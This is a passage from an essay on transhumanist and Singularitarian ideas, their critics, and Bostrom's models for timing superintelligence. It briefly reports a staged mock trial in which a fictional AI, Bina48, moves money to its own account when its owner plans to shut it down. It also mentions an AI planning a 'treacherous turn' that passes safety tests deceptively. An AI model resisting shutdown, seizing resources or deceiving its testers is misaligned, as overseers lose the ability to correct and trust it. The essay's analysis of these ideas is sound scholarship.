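OpenAI then worked with Retro on the Yamanaka factors, four proteins that can turn an adult cell back into a stem cell. The natural proteins convert fewer than one cell in a thousand and take about three weeks. OpenAI's *Accelerating life sciences research* (2025) describes how the company trained a small model on protein sequences and used it to redesign two of the four. Over 30 per cent of the model's versions of the first protein worked better than the natural one, although on average they differed from it by more than 100 of its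 317 amino acids. In ordinary screens, fewer than 10 per cent of variants work better than the natural protein. With the best new versions of both proteins, cells produced more than 50 times as much of certain stem cell markers as with the natural ones.

The high success rate is impressive because the changes were so large. The 50-fold figure measures signs of conversion in a dish, relative to natural proteins that had produced very little, and it doesn't mean that anything lived longer. Cells with the new proteins also had less DNA damage after a toxic drug, but the statistical evidence for this was moderate. A treatment for ageing would also have to rejuvenate cells without turning them fully into stem cells, which can form tumours in the body. OpenAI discloses that Altman is an investor in Retro and says its research team set up the collaboration.

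OpenAI has since moved towards ordinary medicine. In April 2026 it announced GPT-Rosalind, a model for biochemistry and genomics. According to Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026), the company justified the model by citing the 10 to 15 years a new drug takes to reach American patients and the needs of people with rare diseases.

| | Aim | Date | Uploading | "Singularity" |
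|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | Escape velocity, then merging with AI | 2032, then about 2045 | Backup copies of the mind in the 2040s | The merger of people and AI |
| Amodei | A lifespan of 150, then perhaps escape velocity | 2031–2036 if AI comes soon | Possible, but probably later | Rejects a sudden one |
| Hassabis | An end to disease, and longer lives | About 2035 | Not part of these promises | "The era that we're in" |
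| Altman, through Retro | Ten more years of healthy life | None given | Not part of Retro's research | Already here, as of July 2026 |

None of the three company leaders proposes cryonics, which nearly every Extropian reading list included. Amodei says he plays down this kind of idea because he thinks talk of uploaded minds and space travel makes people take the benefits of AI less seriously. He also dislikes the term AGI. Yudkowsky had given similar advice in 2000.

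People may still hold an idea that they leave out of their public promises. In a 2017 essay, Altman called a merger with machines probably the best outcome for humanity, a view almost identical to Kurzweil's. In 2018 he paid a $10,000 deposit to join the waiting list of Nectome, a company that hoped to preserve brains for later uploading, and told MIT Technology Review that he assumed his own brain would be uploaded.

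### Would it have happened anyway?

Worry about intelligent machines is older than any of these groups. Alan Turing said in 1951 that once machines could think, they would soon outstrip people, and that we should expect them to take control at some stage. The transhumanists inherited part of the argument through I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing. *The History of AI Rights Research* (Harris 2022) quotes a 1960 essay in which Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, compared an intelligent machine to a slave whose owner wants him to be both clever and obedient, although the cleverer he is, the more he insists on doing things his own way. The idea of accelerating progress is also older. According to Fisher and Severini, the historian Henry Adams derived a "Law of Acceleration" in 1904 from coal production and later expected progress to become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025.

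Russell has his own reasons for concern, which come from the way AI researchers define success, but he is not a clear case of someone who reached them independently, because the 2009 edition of his textbook already discussed Yudkowsky's work on Friendly AI. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research made modern neural networks possible, is a better example. He heard the case for caution at a meeting with Bostrom in 2015 but went on with his work because, he said, "the prospect of discovery is too sweet". He was persuaded only after seeing what the newest language models could do, and he left Google in 2023 to speak about the dangers.

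The technology would probably have arrived at about the same time without the movements. Hinton and two students set off the boom in neural networks in 2012 with graphics chips and a large public collection of labelled photographs, and Google already had its own neural network group. The companies, however, might look quite different. Hassabis went to great trouble to reach Thiel, and few other rich people in 2010 would have funded research openly described as AGI, though Hassabis could perhaps have found another investor through his record in games and his plan to fund research by selling them. Musk and Altman started OpenAI largely because they did not want Google to control AGI through DeepMind, so if DeepMind had started later or failed, they might not have founded OpenAI.

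If so, people who feared a careless race helped to start one. Fisher and Severini make the related point that believing in transformative AI gives anyone a reason to build it first.

Without the transhumanists and Singularitarians, research on AI risk would probably have begun later, involved fewer people and used different terms. Hinton's change of mind suggests that some scientists would have warned of the risks by 2023 anyway, but they would have had little earlier work to draw on. This is guesswork, because no one can observe what would have happened without these groups, and much of the evidence comes from founders and donors who have reasons to exaggerate or play down their part.

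The promise that AI would advance medicine depended least on the movements. Good had made it in 1962, before the Extropians existed, and companies selling AI would have talked about cures anyway. The movements' influence is easier to see when Amodei moves from curing disease to letting people live as long as they want, because he describes that step with de Grey's term, "escape velocity".

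## Critics of the movements and their replies, 2000 to 2026

Biologists and demographers mostly dispute whether people could live as long as Kurzweil or Amodei expects. Other critics ask why anyone believes in such long lives. Some think the belief is religion expressed in technical terms, and some suspect forecasters of choosing dates early enough to save their own lives. Others object to the believers' politics.

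### Religion in technical terms

In Locus (2007), the novelist Cory Doctorow credits another novelist, Ken MacLeod, with calling the singularity "the rapture of the nerds". In some Protestant traditions, the Rapture is the moment when God gives believers immortal bodies and takes them up to heaven.

In *Apocalyptic AI* (2008), Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, identified three elements of early Jewish and Christian apocalyptic belief: alienation from the present world, hope for a heavenly new one, and the transformation of people so that they can live in it. In *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (2010), he found all three in the books of Moravec and Kurzweil, along with a belief that the outcome is certain.

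| | Ancient apocalyptic belief | Moravec and Kurzweil |
|---|---|---|
| What is wrong now | Evil powers make good people suffer | Bodies make people learn slowly, forget and die |
| The new world | God's kingdom, free of evil | Cyberspace, and later a universe turned into thinking machinery |
| New bodies | Glorified, angelic bodies | Minds running as software |
| The dead | God raises the righteous | Computers simulate dead people so closely that they live again |
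| Why it will happen | God has ordained it | Evolution and exponential progress lead there |

Kurzweil is open about the resemblance to religion. He calls his work a "spiritual quest", and when a documentary maker asked him whether God exists, he answered "Not yet", as Fisher and Severini recount.

Geraci also claims that hopes of uploading result from the Jewish and Christian beliefs that pervade Western culture. His main evidence is a comparison with Japan, where Shinto priests sometimes held rituals when factories installed their first robots, and the roboticist Masahiro Mori wrote that robots have the potential for Buddhahood. The comparison suggests that a culture's religion affects how people think about machines. It is weaker evidence about where the wish to escape death comes from, because that wish is much more widespread.

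James Hughes, a sociologist and transhumanist, argues in *The Politics of Transhumanism and the Techno-millennial Imagination, 1626–2030* (2012) that the Enlightenment took over religious hopes for a better world and better bodies, and that transhumanism inherited them from the Enlightenment. He cites a Buddhist text in which people of a future kingdom live for 80,000 years. He traces the scientific hope for longer life to Francis Bacon, who wrote in 1626 of imaginary scientists working on "the prolongation of life". Condorcet and Benjamin Franklin later expected reason to conquer disease and death.

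*On Not Dying*, by the anthropologist Abou Farman, argues that secular thought contains a conflict. People who reject the soul and the afterlife have to accept death while also trying to postpone it, and have to find meaning in a universe they consider meaningless. Immortalists, who think science can and should defeat death, try to remove the conflict by treating death as a technical problem. Farman did fieldwork among them, but Langford's review, *Biopolitics In Extremis*, finds that the book covers daily life in cryonics facilities less than the philosophy behind them.

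Farman (2019), in *Health beyond the carbon barrier*, describes a mock trial he attended in Florida in 2007, hosted by Terasem, a transhumanist group that promises "joyful immortality". In the fictional case, an AI called Bina48 helps a veteran with an artificial arm win $10 million in an online game. When the veteran plans to shut it down, it moves the money to its own account, and he sues. A real judge, who had asked whether this was like "suing a toaster oven", declared Bina48 a legal person, and the audience cheered. Farman noticed that nobody seemed concerned about the veteran. For this audience, the case also concerned their own future, because a court that denied rights to software might one day deny them to an uploaded human.

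Defenders can accept all these parallels and reply that they show nothing about whether the predictions are true. Georges Lemaître, a Catholic priest, proposed that the universe expanded from a tiny initial state, and some physicists distrusted the idea because it resembled the creation story, but he was largely right. Geraci himself sets aside whether the singularitarians' predictions are accurate. Singularitarians who reject the comparison also argue, in a list that Hughes quotes from Wikipedia, that people would cause the singularity, that its outcome is uncertain, and that it involves no revenge on unbelievers.

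The reply works for claims that have their own evidence, such as the claim that AI can help design drugs, but less well where believers go beyond their evidence. Kurzweil extends his law of accelerating returns back to the formation of the first chemical structures and calls the singularity humanity's "destiny", which trends in computer prices cannot establish. Moravec's writings also don't fit the defenders' list very well. He warned that people who stay too long on Earth may be "eaten" by more advanced minds, a harsh fate for unbelievers even if nobody intends it as revenge.

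*Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, traces the critics' talk of millenarianism to twentieth-century Christian debates about determinism. It argues that if religious origins discredit an idea, they discredit this criticism too.

The parallels may still help predict how believers will behave. Hughes (2002), in *The Politics of Transhumanism 2.0*, observed that the singularity, like the Second Coming, appeals to libertarians partly because it requires no collective action. He also granted that belief in the singularity, unlike other millenarian beliefs, rests on measurable trends. Ten years later he feared violence, because religious and secular groups had both come to believe that the fate of humanity was at stake.

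### Dates within a lifetime

Pattie Maes, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, noticed that some of her male colleagues expected to upload their minds just in time to avoid dying. For a talk in 1993, she collected public predictions of uploading and compared the predicted dates with the year each predictor would turn seventy. According to her colleague Rodney Brooks, the years matched in every case. Maes did not publish the talk or keep the data.

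*The Maes-Garreau Point*, a 2007 essay on The Technium by Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of Wired, turned Maes's observation into a law. The law is also named after Joel Garreau, a journalist who had noticed the same hope. It holds that most favourable predictions about future technology fall just within the predictor's lifetime. Kelly gathered the predictions of the singularity that he could find, and in half of them it came before the predictor's death, assuming that everyone lived to 100. This is much weaker than the pattern Maes reported, because a date can fall within someone's lifetime without falling near the end of it, and 100 is a generous lifespan.

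Stuart Armstrong, who had organised the scoring of Kurzweil's predictions, tested the law with Kaj Sotala of the Singularity Institute. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. For 55 of these, Armstrong and Sotala could estimate how long the predictor would live. They subtracted the expected year of death from the predicted year of AI, so a result of zero would fit the law perfectly. Only 12 of the 55 (22 per cent) came within five years of zero. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that the law was false for these data.

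They did not calculate how many predictions would fall in that range by chance, but a second test avoids this problem. If everyone expected to live to 80 and predicted that AI would arrive in the year they turned 80, a 30-year-old would say AI was 50 years away and a 60-year-old would say 20. The correlation between age and predicted wait would then be −1, whereas no relationship would give 0. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* reports a correlation of −0.017 in a version of the same database.

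Some well-known forecasts also lack this pattern. In 1962, I. J. Good guessed 1978, the year he would turn 62. In 2000, Yudkowsky estimated that AI would arrive in 2020, the year he turned 41. Goertzel's ten-year forecast ended in 2016, the year he turned 50. All three hoped to see the technology, but none of them predicted that it would arrive only at the end of his expected lifetime.

However, both tests concern human-level AI, which would not by itself save anyone's life. AI Impacts points out that the law might still hold for uploading or the singularity, where the motive is stronger. The evidence there consists of Maes's lost data and Kelly's chart. As Kurzweil has aged, he has predicted longevity escape velocity for when he would be 63, then 73, 81 and 84, each an age he could hope to reach. That fits the law, although one man's forecasts can't establish it. Wishful thinking also can't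 explain why Yudkowsky, who expects AI to kill him, thinks it may come soon.

Armstrong and Sotala found better support for another suspicion, that AI is always 15 to 25 years away. They reported that 34 per cent of expert predictions and 39 per cent of non-expert predictions put AI 16 to 25 years ahead. But Grace's *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (2016) showed that they had misread a column in their spreadsheet. The column recorded whether a prediction rested on expert authority, not whether the predictor was an expert, so Kurzweil, Good and Moravec each appeared in both groups. Armstrong then sorted the predictions by the predictors' actual occupations. The mistake does not affect the test of lifetimes.

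| Predictors | AI in 10 to 25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

People who work on AGI expected it much sooner than other AI researchers did. They may be hopeful because they work on it, or they may have chosen the work because they already thought AGI was near. The numbers can't show which explanation is right, and each group was small. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, still lists the tendency to put AGI 15 to 25 years away as a known bias but warns that the finding rests on limited data.

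### The TESCREAL thesis

In 2023 the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, who had co-led Google's ethical AI team, and the philosopher Émile Torres began using the acronym TESCREAL for seven sets of ideas that they think belong together. Their paper, "The TESCREAL Bundle", appeared in the journal First Monday in April 2024. Torres explains each part of the acronym in the Truthdig article "The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares".

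| Part | Meaning | Place in the bundle, according to Torres |
|---|---|---|
| Transhumanism | Using technology to overcome biological limits | The "backbone" |
| Extropianism | The outlook of Max More's group | The first organised transhumanist movement |
| Singularitarianism | Expecting the singularity or working towards it | The way to a technological utopia |
| Cosmism | Goertzel's philosophy of merging with machines and spreading through the universe | "Transhumanism on steroids" |
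| Rationalism | The movement around the LessWrong forum, which tries to improve people's reasoning | Transhumanists founded it |
| Effective altruism | Using evidence and calculation to do the most good | Rationalists turning to ethics |
| Longtermism | The view that improving the far future is a moral priority, because most people may live then | The "galaxy brain" on top |

Gebru and Torres make historical, causal and moral claims, and a reader can accept some without the others.

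Gebru and Torres argue that the TESCREAL bundle of movements descends from the British and American eugenics movement and that its communities overlap. The communities do overlap, since Bostrom and Yudkowsky each belong to several of these movements. There is also a link to eugenics, because Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism", was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. Jaiswal (2025) explains in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary of their paper, that Gebru and Torres distinguish a first wave of eugenics, which tried to control who had children, from a second wave since the 1990s, which relies on genetic technology. They place the bundle in the second wave.

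Hughes replies that almost all transhumanists today defend reproductive freedom and consider selective breeding a distraction from gene therapies that everyone could use. Forced sterilisation is morally very different from a free choice, but that difference doesn't answer the whole charge, because people who reject force can still rank others by intelligence. The charge fits life extension less well than it fits embryo selection, since a drug against ageing would not favour one family's genes over another's.

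Torres's evidence includes Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risk, which mentions the possibility that less intelligent people will have more children until humanity becomes "less brainy but more fertile". In the same passage, however, Bostrom noted that intelligence scores were rising and said that evolution was too slow to matter before other technologies arrived.

A message Bostrom sent to the Extropians' mailing list in 1996, when he was a 23-year-old student, is more damaging. In a discussion about blunt speech, he wrote "Blacks are more stupid than whites", said he thought it was true, and used a racial slur to illustrate how people would hear it. Torres found the message, and in January 2023 Bostrom published an apology, repudiating the message and calling it disgusting. He said he would leave it to experts to debate whether genes contribute to differences between groups. Torres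 objects that Bostrom apologised for the slur without withdrawing the claim about intelligence. Bostrom later reported that Oxford investigators had found his apology sincere and did not consider him a racist.

Critics have also pointed to money from Jeffrey Epstein, the financier and convicted sex offender. The New York Times reported in July 2019 that an Epstein charity had given $20,000 in 2011 to the World Transhumanist Association, now Humanity+. His foundation gave $100,000 towards Goertzel's salary, according to Goertzel's résumé. Goertzel told the newspaper that he did not want to talk about Epstein and found the reports about him "pretty disturbing". The gifts raise questions about the recipients' judgement but don't show that they shared Epstein's views.

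*The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's research institute, DAIR, presents Gebru and Torres's paper as the answer to how AGI became a dominant goal in AI. Torres accepts that Microsoft and Google want profit but considers the ideology an equally important part of the explanation. The careers of Legg and Hassabis give this view some support. But Chinese companies with no known ties to the Extropians are also trying to build AGI, so competition can keep the race going regardless of what started it.

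The thesis also covers people who want opposite things. Yudkowsky wants governments to stop AGI, and the investor Marc Andreessen, who once called himself a "TESCREAList" online, wants to build it faster. Torres says they share a belief in a technological paradise and disagree about the risk. That helps explain why they argue about the same questions, but it doesn't help predict which side anyone will take.

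Gebru and Torres argue that nobody can properly test a machine meant to do everything, because testers need to know what a system is for. They want developers to build systems with defined uses, and they accuse companies of using talk of extinction to avoid responsibility for present harms to workers, users and the environment. This argument does not depend on transhumanism's connection with eugenics.

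Torres also warns that longtermists could justify almost anything for the sake of trillions of future people, and cites Yudkowsky's support for air strikes on data centres. Yudkowsky had proposed that governments, not individuals, use such strikes to enforce an international treaty. He also didn't need longtermism to reach that conclusion, because someone who believes that AGI will kill all eight billion people now alive already has a reason to accept extreme measures.

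*Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) summarises a related charge of elitism made by some AI ethics researchers. They say that rich people worry about extinction because it is the only harm from AI likely to reach them, while biased systems already hurt minorities. This may explain why some people focus on extinction, but extinction would kill the poor too.

### Transhumanists on the left

Transhumanists themselves made the accusation of elitism before the acronym existed. In 2002 Hughes described much of the movement's politics as the product of "elitist, male, American libertarianism". He cited a poll of the Extropians' list that year in which more than 80 per cent of respondents were male, over half were under 30, and 56 per cent called themselves libertarians or anarchists. He also quoted Moravec, who, when asked what robots would do to society, said that it hardly mattered what people did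 because they would be "left behind like the second stage of a rocket".

Hughes wanted a democratic transhumanism, and he could point to predecessors. Haldane and Bernal were Marxists. In the 1970s the Iranian-American futurist FM-2030 proposed replacing elected governments with direct electronic voting. The feminist Shulamith Firestone thought artificial wombs would free women from patriarchy. By 2012 Hughes counted among the movement's branches a Mormon association and the "technoprogressives", who combine enhancement with social reform. Not all of this variety reflects well on the movement, since his 2002 survey also covers "neo-Nazi transhumanism".

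Hughes and Eli Sennesh, a researcher at Vanderbilt University, replied to Gebru and Torres in the essay "Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL". They argue that the label reduces a complicated set of philosophies to a single plot by a Silicon Valley elite, and that the left needs its own futurism. They were still discussing the acronym's flaws two years later, on Bungacast's *Are We Living in Fast Times* (2025). In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan also questions whether the label explains anything about the people building AI.

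Gebru and Torres describe shared beliefs and donors, and they accept that many people in the AGI race don't hold the ideology, so "conspiracy" is too strong a word for what they allege. But Hughes and Sennesh are right that the bundle contains serious conflicts. Goertzel noted one in his review of Bostrom, between people who put humanity's long-term future first and people who hope to escape death themselves. Hughes's examples show that transhumanist ideas can go with left-wing politics, but they don't show that the left has had much influence on AI companies. He himself describes the libertarian wing as funded by Peter Thiel, and no technoprogressive has had a comparable backer.

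More recent work makes narrower claims. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025) identifies in AI executives' talk a belief that technology solves problems better than any other approach, and treats transhumanism as one expression of it. Longtermism can support this belief when people say that humanity's future requires AGI, or give them a reason to resist it when they fear extinction. This account leaves room for disagreements that the acronym tends to hide. Fisher and Severini leave aside whether AGI would be good or bad, and argue that believers and sceptics differ mainly over how technology has changed in the past and how far ahead anyone can predict.

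Adam Becker, a science journalist trained as an astrophysicist, combines several of these criticisms in *More Everything Forever* (2025). He describes an "ideology of technological salvation" that reduces every problem to a technical one, suits companies that need to keep growing, and promises escape from all limits, including death. Unlike critics who mainly trace the ideas' origins, Becker also argues that many of the ideas are false. He attacks plans for cities on Mars and the assumption that exponential growth can continue indefinitely.

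A rough calculation supports him on growth. Humanity uses about 2 × 10¹³ watts, and the Sun gives off about 4 × 10²⁶. If energy use grew by 3 per cent a year, it would exceed the Sun's entire output in about a thousand years. That is a good objection to promises of endless expansion, but it may not apply to a cure for ageing, which might need only a few more decades of progress.

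## Does delaying AI cost lives? The argument from 2003 to 2026

If a cure for ageing is only a few decades of progress away, many people alive today will die shortly before it arrives, and faster research would save some of them. Nick Bostrom has examined this argument in more detail than almost anyone. His two main papers on it reach different conclusions, but these are compatible because he counts different people in each. In 2003 he concluded that humanity should put safety far ahead of speed. In 2026 he calculated that people alive today could gain by accepting a large risk of extinction.

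### Why safety came first in 2003

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) begins with the possible lives lost by delaying space settlement. Stars are burning fuel that a civilisation spread across space could use to support life. Bostrom estimated that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, contains about 10¹³ stars, and that each could support 10 billion people. On these estimates, every second of delay in settling it would lose more than ten trillion possible lives. If minds ran on computers built around the stars, the loss would be about 10²⁹ possible lives a second.

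Bostrom concluded from this that lowering the risk of extinction matters more than developing technology as fast as possible. Galaxies last for billions of years, while people can realistically change the date of settlement by only years or decades. Suppose the settled future would last a billion years. A delay of ten million years would lose 1 per cent of it, and a 1 per cent chance of extinction would lose the same amount on average. So someone who wants as many good lives as possible should accept a delay of ten million years to lower the risk of extinction by one percentage point.

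Many philosophers reject the argument's premise that creating a happy person is a benefit comparable to saving one. On a person-affecting view, only people who exist or will exist anyway count, so the future lives that extinction would prevent don't make it worse. Bostrom reasoned that, on this view, if nobody alive in 2003 could live to see the settlement of space, extinction would take about 40 years of life from each of the six billion people then alive. He thought that would be a very large disaster, but roughly on the same scale as world poverty, hunger and disease.

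Bostrom doubted, however, that anyone could reasonably put the chance of a singularity or a breakthrough in life extension within current lifetimes below 1 per cent. People who lived to see one might gain billions of years of experience. They could miss that chance by dying in a catastrophe that killed everyone, or by dying of old age just before the technology arrived. Bostrom wrote that a person-affecting utilitarian would have to balance the caution that reduces the first danger against the speed that reduces the second, but he didn't say where the balance lay.

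### The dragon

*The Fable of the Dragon-Tyrant* (Bostrom, 2002), which the Journal of Medical Ethics republished in 2005, makes the moral case against accepting death from ageing. A dragon demands ten thousand people a day, and later a hundred thousand. The king builds a railway to deliver them, and the whole system eventually uses a seventh of the economy, about the share the United States spent on healthcare. He sends his army after a tiger that has killed one farmer but overlooks a petition from engineers who think they can build a missile to kill the dragon.

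At a public hearing, the king's adviser on morality says that the finitude of life is a blessing and that killing the dragon would undermine human dignity. Bostrom took much of this speech almost word for word from real critics of life extension, such as the bioethicist Leon Kass. Then a small boy says he wants his granny back, the crowd sides with him, and the king pays for the missile. Goertzel's 2010 remark about his own grandmother resembles the boy's plea.

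The fable is a persuasive argument against accepting something because it has always happened. Bostrom calculates that if a cure came in 25 years instead of 24, more people would die as a result than live in Canada. He adds that he wants people to have more healthy years, and that extra years of sickness would be pointless.

The comparison is weaker when it comes to what would happen after ageing was defeated. The dragon only kills, whereas ageing and death also affect how long people hold power and how much room there is for new generations. Bostrom mentions overpopulation and suggests having children later or settling space. His main answer is that societies exist for the benefit of the people in them, so a social order that needs its members to die has its priorities wrong. That is a good reason to change the social order, but it doesn't guarantee that the change would go well.

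The story's ending complicates its moral. A week before the planned launch, the chief scientist says the missile is ready. Launching at once would save 700,000 people, but a miss would set the project back about four years. The king thinks for almost an hour and tells her to check everything again. At 100,000 deaths a day, 146 million people would die in four years, so the extra week saves lives on balance if it lowers the chance of a miss by more than about half a percentage point. After the dragon falls, the king regrets only that they started so late.

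Bostrom's later advice about AI follows the same pattern of haste in the early stages and caution at the end. But the king could build a second missile if the first one missed, while nobody would be left to try again if a superintelligence killed everyone.

### The 97 per cent limit

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom quantified the trade-off between the risks of building superintelligence and the deaths that occur while it is delayed (Bostrom, 2026). He compares building it to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise be fatal. He argues that Russian roulette is a poor comparison because a person who declines to play stays healthy, whereas about 170,000 people die every day without superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares say that if anyone builds it, everyone dies, and Bostrom replies that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies".

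He starts with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Global life expectancy is about 73 and half the world's people are younger than their early thirties, so he gives the average person 40 more years without it. With it, he supposes that medicine could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country. Such a person has a risk of death of about 0.07 per cent a year. If the risk never changes, the average remaining lifespan is 1 divided by the yearly risk:

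1 / 0.0007 ≈ 1,400 years

The same rule explains why it takes an average of six rolls of a die to get a six. The average is higher than the typical result because half of these people would die within about 970 years, mostly from accidents and violence.

Let x be the chance that the launch immediately kills everyone. Launching raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) · 1,400 > 40

which holds if x is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 per cent. A 3 per cent chance of success is enough, because the prize is 35 times as long as the life at stake.

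The general formula lets the reader change the assumptions. Let m₀ and m₁ be the yearly risks of death before and after a successful launch, and q₀ and q₁ the quality of life before and after. Launching is then better if

x < 1 − (q₀ · m₁) / (q₁ · m₀)

If superintelligence doesn't cure ageing and only raises people's remaining years from 40 to 60, the limit falls to 1 − 40/60, or 33 per cent. If those 60 years are also twice as good, it rises to 67 per cent. The 97 per cent figure therefore depends almost entirely on the claim that superintelligence would cure ageing, which biologists and demographers dispute.

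### How long to wait

Nobody has to choose between now and never. If researchers make AI safer each year, waiting lowers the risk of catastrophe but lets more people die in the meantime. Bostrom assumes that the risk starts at p₀ and falls by a fixed percentage each year. The best waiting time is then

t = (1/r) · ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

where r is the continuous rate at which the risk falls. For example, r is 0.105 if the risk falls by 10 per cent a year. If the formula gives a negative number, the best time to launch is now. It produces the following waits.

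| Risk if launched now | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year | Risk falls 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | None | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | None | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 95% | 31 years | 15 years | 4.8 years | 2.0 years |

In the model, long waits make sense only when the risk is high and falls slowly. A short wait is enough if the risk falls quickly, and if it hardly falls at all, people die during the wait for very little gain in safety. The best time to launch can also come while considerable risk remains. When the risk falls by 10 per cent a year, that time comes once the risk reaches about 19 per cent.

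According to the table, humanity should launch at once even with a 50 per cent chance of extinction if the risk falls by only 1 per cent a year. Waiting a year would raise the chance of success from 50 to 50.5 per cent, a relative gain of 1 per cent. In the model, 2.5 per cent of people die during that year, so the loss from waiting outweighs the gain.

But an annual death rate of 2.5 per cent is far too high for the near future. It comes from spreading 40 years of remaining life over a constant yearly risk, when most people are young and face most of their risk of death much later. Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day amounts to about 0.8 per cent of the world's population a year. At that rate, waiting a year gains more expected life than it loses, so the advice to launch at once with a 50 per cent risk is wrong on the model's own terms. Realistic death rates would also roughly double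 the wait of 9.4 years. The model's logic holds, but it overstates how many people would die because of a short delay.

Bostrom then adds two features of ordinary choices. The first is that people often care less about benefits the further away they are, even apart from the chance of dying first. Economists represent this with a discount rate. At 3 per cent a year, 1,400 years of life are worth about as much as 33 undiscounted years, and 40 years are worth about 18. Discounting lowers the limit in the simple choice between now and never from 97 to 44 per cent, and lengthens the wait in the timing model from 9.4 to 11.3 years.

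A better quality of life after a successful launch, by contrast, shortens the best wait. If life is twice as good, the wait falls from 11.3 years to 6.7, and if it is ten times as good, to 4.1. Further improvement makes little difference because people still have to reach that future, so the best wait never falls below about three and a half years in this example.

Bostrom also allows for people who value extra years less the more they already have. Few people, he notes, would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately. He finds that adjusting for this preference, using estimates from health economics, makes waiting somewhat more attractive but doesn't change the overall pattern. Someone with the preferences in his main version would still accept the coin flip if heads multiplied their remaining years by a little more than two and a half. Many people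 would refuse that too. The estimates also come from questions about ordinary medical choices, which may be a poor guide to how people feel about a thousand extra years.

### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

Safety research may not advance at a steady pace. Bostrom divides the future into the time before AGI is ready and any deliberate pause between that point and large-scale use. Before AGI exists, researchers can only study weaker systems and guess which lessons will carry over. Once it exists, they can test it under controlled conditions and use it to help with the research. He expects very fast progress at that point for some weeks or months, fast progress for about another year, several years at the pre-AGI pace, and then very slow progress indefinitely.

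If he is right, a month of waiting improves safety most just after AGI becomes available. He sums up the resulting policy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In his models, it is often best to pause for a few months or a few years at that stage. In some cases it is also best to develop AGI faster beforehand, so that researchers reach that period sooner and fewer people die in the meantime.

The advice works only if researchers can safely study an AI that might be able to kill everyone, and can learn something from the results. In another model, the initial risk is one of seven equally likely values from 1 to 99 per cent, and researchers run a safety test each time they have cut the risk by another fifth. A system with a 30 per cent risk fails the test 30 per cent of the time. By the first test, the average risk has fallen to 40 per cent, and passing it lowers the estimate to about 24 per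 cent.

These tests are fairly crude, and Bostrom notes that they can't reliably distinguish a 10 per cent risk from a 20 per cent one. But they rely on more dangerous systems failing more often. An AI planning the "treacherous turn" that Bostrom described in 2014 might pass more tests than a safer but clumsier one, which would make it much harder to justify rushing to the testing stage.

The plan also depends on someone being able to stop at the right moment. Bostrom accepts that intense competition drives companies before AGI arrives, but hopes that company leaders or governments will have more choice afterwards. Speeding up the first stage could make that choice less likely if it leaves several rivals close together. He thinks a company with a clear lead could use it to pause, but in early 2026 he judged any such lead to be only a few months.

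### Who counts, and who decides

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, calls the position abhorrent in present circumstances. He says Bostrom has long been one of the biggest influences on his thinking about AI, and that the paper shocked him because Bostrom's earlier work had helped persuade people to care about future generations. He accuses Bostrom of setting up a "motte-and-bailey", in which someone makes a bold claim, here that humanity should hurry, and retreats under criticism to a modest one, that hurrying follows from a particular moral view.

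Bostrom limits his claims in the paper, writing that its analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy and leaving the interests of possible future generations for later work. In replies to readers, he added that he doesn't consider the person-affecting view correct as a complete account of ethics, but thinks it deserves some weight and that philosophers should work out what each such view implies. He also denied that the 97 per cent figure describes an acceptable risk, since it shows only when life expectancy goes up. But he granted that people might well quote the paper in the way Häggström fears. The comparison with surgery makes this more likely, because it appears in the first line of the abstract without the moral assumption behind it.

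That assumption matters a great deal, because ageing kills individuals but leaves humanity in existence, while extinction ends both. If the simple model is changed so that each person values humanity's survival as much as 1,400 extra years of their own life, and humanity would survive without superintelligence, the limit falls from 97 to 49 per cent. It falls to 9 per cent if people value humanity's survival ten times as much. According to *Astronomical Waste*, the extra lifespan of people now alive hardly matters.

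One reader asked what would have happened if earlier generations had reasoned the same way. In the simple model, any generation with more than a 3 per cent chance of living for 1,400 years should have been willing to risk the existence of all later generations to take it. Bostrom replied that governments do far more for their current citizens than for people who might live thousands of years from now. That is true, but people can discount future generations heavily and still care whether there are any, just as a government that spends little on the distant future could still regard the end of its country as a disaster.

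A person-affecting view need not be selfish, since it can count everyone alive equally. But existing people want more than long and pleasant lives. They also want their children to live and the world to go on. Bostrom argues that the wish for relatives to do well largely cancels out, since grandparents might accept a delay for their grandchildren's sake, while grandchildren might accept more risk to save their grandparents. This argument covers only relatives who are already alive. Häggström objects that he cares about future generations too, and Bostrom agrees in his replies that a wish for the world not to end would need a separate analysis.

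People alive today would also want different launch dates. If the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year, Bostrom's formula implies that someone with ten years left to live should want to wait only about four months, and someone with sixty years left about 13 years. People who are poor or in pain also have less to lose. Bostrom argues that the best launch date moves earlier if society gives extra weight to the worst off, as some theories of justice recommend.

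He considers the opposite view, that a person who has lived for about seventy years has had a full life and gains little from more. This would favour the young and a later launch. He replies that people may think this only because old age now brings illness and loneliness. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The patients valued their remaining time, but the study doesn't show whether they would have wanted to live for centuries more.

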